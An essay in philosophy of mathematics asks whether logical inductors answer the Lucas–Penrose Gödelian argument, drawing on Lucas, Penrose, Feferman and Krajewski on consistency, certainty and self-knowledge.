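One reason to believe that PA is consistent is that nobody has found a contradiction in the arithmetic based on Giuseppe Peano's axioms, which he published in 1889. Logicians found contradictions in some other systems within ten years of publication. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his system of arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell told him about a contradiction in 1902. Alonzo Church published a system of logic in 1932, and two of his students showed in 1935 that it was inconsistent. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 that was found to be inconsistent in 1942.

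A computable process can learn from this kind of experience. A logical inductor learns to reject lists of inconsistent theories before it finds the contradictions, and it learns to expect no contradiction in PA within any computable length. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as learning to trust PA "inductively". In practice, this is a large part of mathematicians' trust in PA, since nobody will ever read a proof with Ack(10, 10) symbols.

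Lucas argues informally that people are consistent because they are selective about what they accept and withdraw contradictions. The same reasons apply to a logical inductor, since its price for "0 = 1" converges to zero and traders profit from contradictions until the prices change.

Lucas made a related point in reply to Hutton, who had modelled a mind as choosing independently whether to accept each of many propositions, and had calculated that it would very probably accept an inconsistent set. For example, if each of 1,000 topics carried an independent 1% chance of contradiction, the chance of avoiding any contradiction would be about 1 in 23,000. Lucas (2003) objects in *This Gödel is killing me*, first published in 1976, that people decide what to accept in light of what they already believe. This is a good objection to Hutton's model, but a logical inductor doesn't compute its prices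 independently either.

People can also prove that PA is consistent. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) points to Gerhard Gentzen's proof, which uses a form of induction that extends beyond the ordinary numbers into the infinite ordinals and that PA can't justify. Lucas accepts that such a proof depends on its own principles being consistent, and that Russell's discovery gives us some reason to question this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can check PA from outside it, but it isn't clear that we can check ourselves in the same way.

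Feferman adds that we can be confident in ordinary mathematics without believing in a universe of abstract sets. Logicians have shown that various strong-looking systems are consistent if certain weaker ones are, and he thinks that all the mathematics used in science can be carried out in a system that reduces to PA in this way. A logical inductor can use these results. If PA proves that F is consistent whenever F′ is, then the inductor's limiting probability for Con(F) is at least as high as its limiting probability for Con(F′).

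### Errors and unassailable belief

Penrose would say that none of this concerns the kind of belief he has in mind. His 1996 reply is about an idealised mathematician and all the proof methods that people could in principle use. He thinks the purpose of a proof is to produce belief, and that anyone who believes what a system proves must also believe that the system is sound.

Chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* applies this to robots that put a star next to the mathematical claims they regard as unassailable. Penrose allows that the robots can make mistakes, but says they could in principle find and correct their errors. He also argues that only finitely many starred claims matter for his purposes, so enough checking should remove all the relevant errors. Moravec (1995) notes in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* that a dialogue between a human and a robot summarises about 200 pages of the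 book. The robot is sure that its starred claims are free of error, and the human uses this to trap it.

Setting errors aside changes which set of claims we are talking about, though it seems reasonable because we don't usually learn much about arithmetic from someone's slips. On any given day, a program can list the claims that the robots have starred so far. But the claims that survive *every* future correction are the final answers of a trial-and-error process, and there may be no program that lists those. So the robots could be entirely mechanical and still have no system F of the kind Penrose needs.

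Considering only finitely many claims doesn't solve this problem. For any finite list, some program prints exactly the correct claims on it, but the robots would have to know which program that is, or that they had checked for long enough. A logical inductor has the same difficulty. For any finite list of theorems, there is a day after which it gives every theorem on the list a probability above 99%, but no program can work out such a day for every list.

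This reply doesn't show that the inductor's beliefs are unassailable. If "unassailable" means that no further thought could give any reason for doubt, a price of 99 cents isn't enough. A robot that reasoned like an inductor would escape the trap in the dialogue by declining to say that its starred claims are certainly free of error. Penrose could fairly answer that such a robot lacks something he believes mathematicians have.

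### Certainty only about theorems

A serious limitation is that only theorems have a limiting price of $1, so the Gödelian can say that, as far as certainty goes, an inductor over PA is just PA with a very slow method of reaching the same theorems.

In a 1996 talk, Lucas compares his argument to two examinations. In the first, the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency. If the machine passes, the second tests whether it can produce its own Gödel sentence as true. Suppose the machine is a logical inductor over PA that assigns Con(PA) a probability of 99.5% in the limit. PA proves that PA's Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so the inductor also assigns that sentence 99.5% in the limit. Whether it passes the second examination depends on what counts as producing a sentence as true.

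If recognising soundness requires certainty, the inductor fails. But Lucas doesn't require certainty from people. He says you can know the time of the next train from a timetable without ruling out a derailment. By that standard, a probability of 99.5% seems to be enough. The inductor would then assert the sentences whose price is high enough, but these needn't be closed under deduction, and there may be no program that can list them.

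Feferman quotes George Boolos on this gap in the argument. Boolos observed that we can say a Turing machine can represent a mind without specifying *how* it does so. Lucas assumes that the machine outputs theorems, but a logical inductor outputs prices, so we have to decide which prices count as assertions before we can apply Gödel's theorem.

### A price that can be one cent

The low probability is harder to explain away. People say they can see that PA is consistent, but a logical inductor over PA may give PA's consistency a limiting probability of 1%.

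Part of the difference comes from letting people use stronger assumptions than the inductor. People often argue that PA is consistent because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. This argument uses a notion of truth that set theory can define but PA can't. If we let people use set theory, we should let the inductor use it too. An inductor over ZFC has a limiting price of $1 for Con(PA), because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

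The question then becomes whether ZFC is consistent, and people are less sure they can see that it is. Feferman thinks it is highly problematic to assume that there is a definite totality of all sets of natural numbers. He also quotes a 1930s lecture in which Gödel said that interpreting the axioms of set theory as meaningful statements requires a kind of Platonism that "does not even produce the conviction that they are consistent".

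But this doesn't completely answer the objection. If you somehow learned that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within 1 symbol, within 2 symbols, and so on for every ordinary number, you would conclude that ZFC is consistent. In the limit, an inductor over ZFC gives each of these statements probability 1, but it can still give Con(ZFC) a probability of only 1%, because it doesn't rule out a proof of a contradiction whose length is a nonstandard number. The Gödelian can say that people understand what the ordinary numbers are and the inductor does not.

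Krajewski accepts that we can't fully describe our notion of a natural number, and regards this as a genuine consequence of Gödel's theorems. But it doesn't follow that machines can't use the notion. The trial-and-error machine treats "all numbers pass this test" as true until an ordinary number fails, and nonstandard numbers never affect its answers. So a machine can eventually be right about every such claim, though it can't also have coherent probabilities in the limit. There is no evidence that people can do both.

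I think the objection still succeeds against logical inductors in particular, because the probability they converge to for the consistency of their own axioms doesn't reflect the evidence. We can build an inductor that converges to 99%, but the designer would have chosen that number.

### Guarantees without a date

We don't know when even the inductor's well-founded beliefs become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows, and they would still hold if the inductor's prices on finitely many days were changed. So the theorems alone don't show that its confidence in a bounded consistency statement is reliable on day 1,000, or even on day 10¹⁰⁰.

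The inductor can partly check this for itself. Suppose its price for "PA has no contradiction within 2ⁿ symbols" stays above 99 cents from day N onwards. For each n, PA can prove that this price stays above 99 cents on every day from N to Ack(n, n), because running the inductor for that long would confirm it. By provability induction, the inductor becomes nearly certain of this by day n. It therefore comes to believe that its guarantee already holds and will keep holding for an enormous time.

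But this second belief also becomes reliable only after some unknown day, and the same would be true of a third belief about the second. The inductor also can't be certain that the guarantee will last forever. For an inductor with the extra line that sets all prices to zero if PA turns out to be inconsistent, "the price stays above 99 cents forever" implies that PA is consistent. The limiting price of that statement therefore can't be higher than that of Con(PA), which might be 1 cent.

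Mathematicians don't know when they have stopped making mistakes either. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and other mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. During that time, they presumably felt much the same about it as about correct proofs.

We have a long record of people's successes and failures in arithmetic, which gives us a reason to trust their calculations today, but the logical induction criterion gives us no such reason to trust an inductor today. If we ran a particular inductor and it performed well for many years, we could trust it on the same grounds as we trust people, but this trust would come from its record, not from the theorems.

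### Who proves the theorems?

The Gödelian can also point out that people proved the theorems about logical inductors. Perhaps the inductor is like an accurate thermometer, which has no understanding of why its readings are correct.

An inductor can learn more about itself than this implies. With the extra line, an inductor over PA becomes certain in the limit that it satisfies the logical induction criterion. It can't establish that PA is consistent, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't prove that either. They assume it in their results about convergence and coherence.

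If we take the assumption that PA is consistent from set theory, another machine can do the same. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that an inductor over PA learns to believe the bounded consistency statements. An inductor over ZFC becomes certain of both facts. It is then an outside observer of the inductor over PA, as we are, but it can't become certain that its own axioms are consistent.

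Someone might reply that people can always take the next step and judge the observer too. Lucas claims slightly less in his 1996 talk. He says that he can show he is different from any particular computer, though he isn't better than all computers taken together. To show this difference, he still needs to know that the machine in question is consistent.

Krajewski says he can prove that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically is inconsistent. The idea can be reconstructed in a simplified form. Suppose you have a rule that a program can follow, and for every consistent machine it gives you an arithmetical sentence that the machine doesn't assert:

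1. Build a machine that asserts everything that follows from all the sentences your rule ever gives you.
2. If this machine were consistent, your rule would give you a sentence that the machine doesn't assert.
3. But the machine asserts every sentence your rule gives you, so it can't be consistent.
4. The sentences you have been asserting therefore contradict each other.

Lucas would deny that he follows such a rule. He says in his talk that continuing the argument through the infinite ordinals requires new names for them, that no algorithm can supply all these names, and that people invent them by "the exercise of ingenuity". This avoids the contradiction, but only by assuming what the argument was supposed to prove, that human ingenuity can always do something that no program can.

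Krajewski reports that in 1972 Gödel told Hao Wang there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, and that we might even discover it empirically. But he said we couldn't *prove* that it was equivalent, or that all its theorems about numbers were correct. A logical inductor shows that a machine could believe something about its own reliability without such a proof.

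### Do people meet the standard?

The objections require an unassailable belief in one's own consistency, held from a known date and without outside help. It is doubtful that people have such a belief. Frege, Church and Quine were among the best logicians of their time, and each proposed an inconsistent system. Wang reports that Gödel regarded mathematical intuition as fallible.

Lucas answers that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that an inconsistent system would assert every sentence, which most people don't do, so an inconsistent system can't represent them. But this holds only if the system draws every consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor's beliefs about the digits of π can contradict each other without leading it to assert that 0 = 1. People could also have inconsistent beliefs without asserting every sentence, especially if they never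 notice the contradiction.

He also suggests that we have to presuppose our own consistency in order to think at all, much as we presuppose that the future will resemble the past. He may be right, but having to assume that we are consistent doesn't make us consistent. If a presupposition is good enough for people, we could also give one to a machine, by writing a program that assumes its axioms are consistent until it finds a contradiction.

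Feferman's criticism of Penrose is useful because he had no wish to defend mechanism. In 1995 he was convinced that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he still thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. His own reason was that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. That may describe mathematicians well, but a logical inductor is a machine that also forms beliefs without waiting for a search through proofs to finish.

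### Proof, certainty and good reason

If recognising your own soundness means proving it, the claim that no machine can do this is correct for any machine whose provable statements form a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Logical induction doesn't change that. But on this reading the Gödelian has no argument that people are different from machines, because there is no reason to think that people can prove their own soundness either. Krajewski accepts that we can't rigorously prove our own consistency, a claim he calls "Gödel's Unknowability Thesis".

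If recognising soundness means being certain of it, the answer depends on what certainty involves. A logical inductor with consistent axioms can't become certain in the limit that they are consistent. But a program that assumes its axioms are consistent until it finds a contradiction gives their consistency a probability of 1 from the beginning, and if they are consistent, it is right. Penrose would say that this isn't real certainty, because the program has no insight into why its axioms are consistent. He may be right, but if real certainty has to obey the rules behind Löb's theorem, no consistent reasoner, human or machine, can be certain of its own consistency.

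The remaining possibility is that recognising your own soundness means being confident of it with good reason, which is all Lucas claims for people. Gödel's theorems don't prevent a machine from doing this. A logical inductor can, without contradiction, give a high probability to the consistency of its axioms, know approximately what that probability is, and defer to its later probabilities. So the general argument that no machine could have such confidence fails.

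Logical inductors eventually have good reason for their confidence in bounded consistency, because their probabilities come from a method that reliably separates lists of true statements from lists of false ones, even if they have no way to determine when it has become reliable. They have no such reason for their confidence in full consistency, since one inductor's 99% is no better supported than another's 1%. For a high probability to count as recognition, a machine would need evidence about which figure is closer to right. Recognising soundness is harder still, because an inductor over a consistent theory with a false axiom becomes certain of that axiom.
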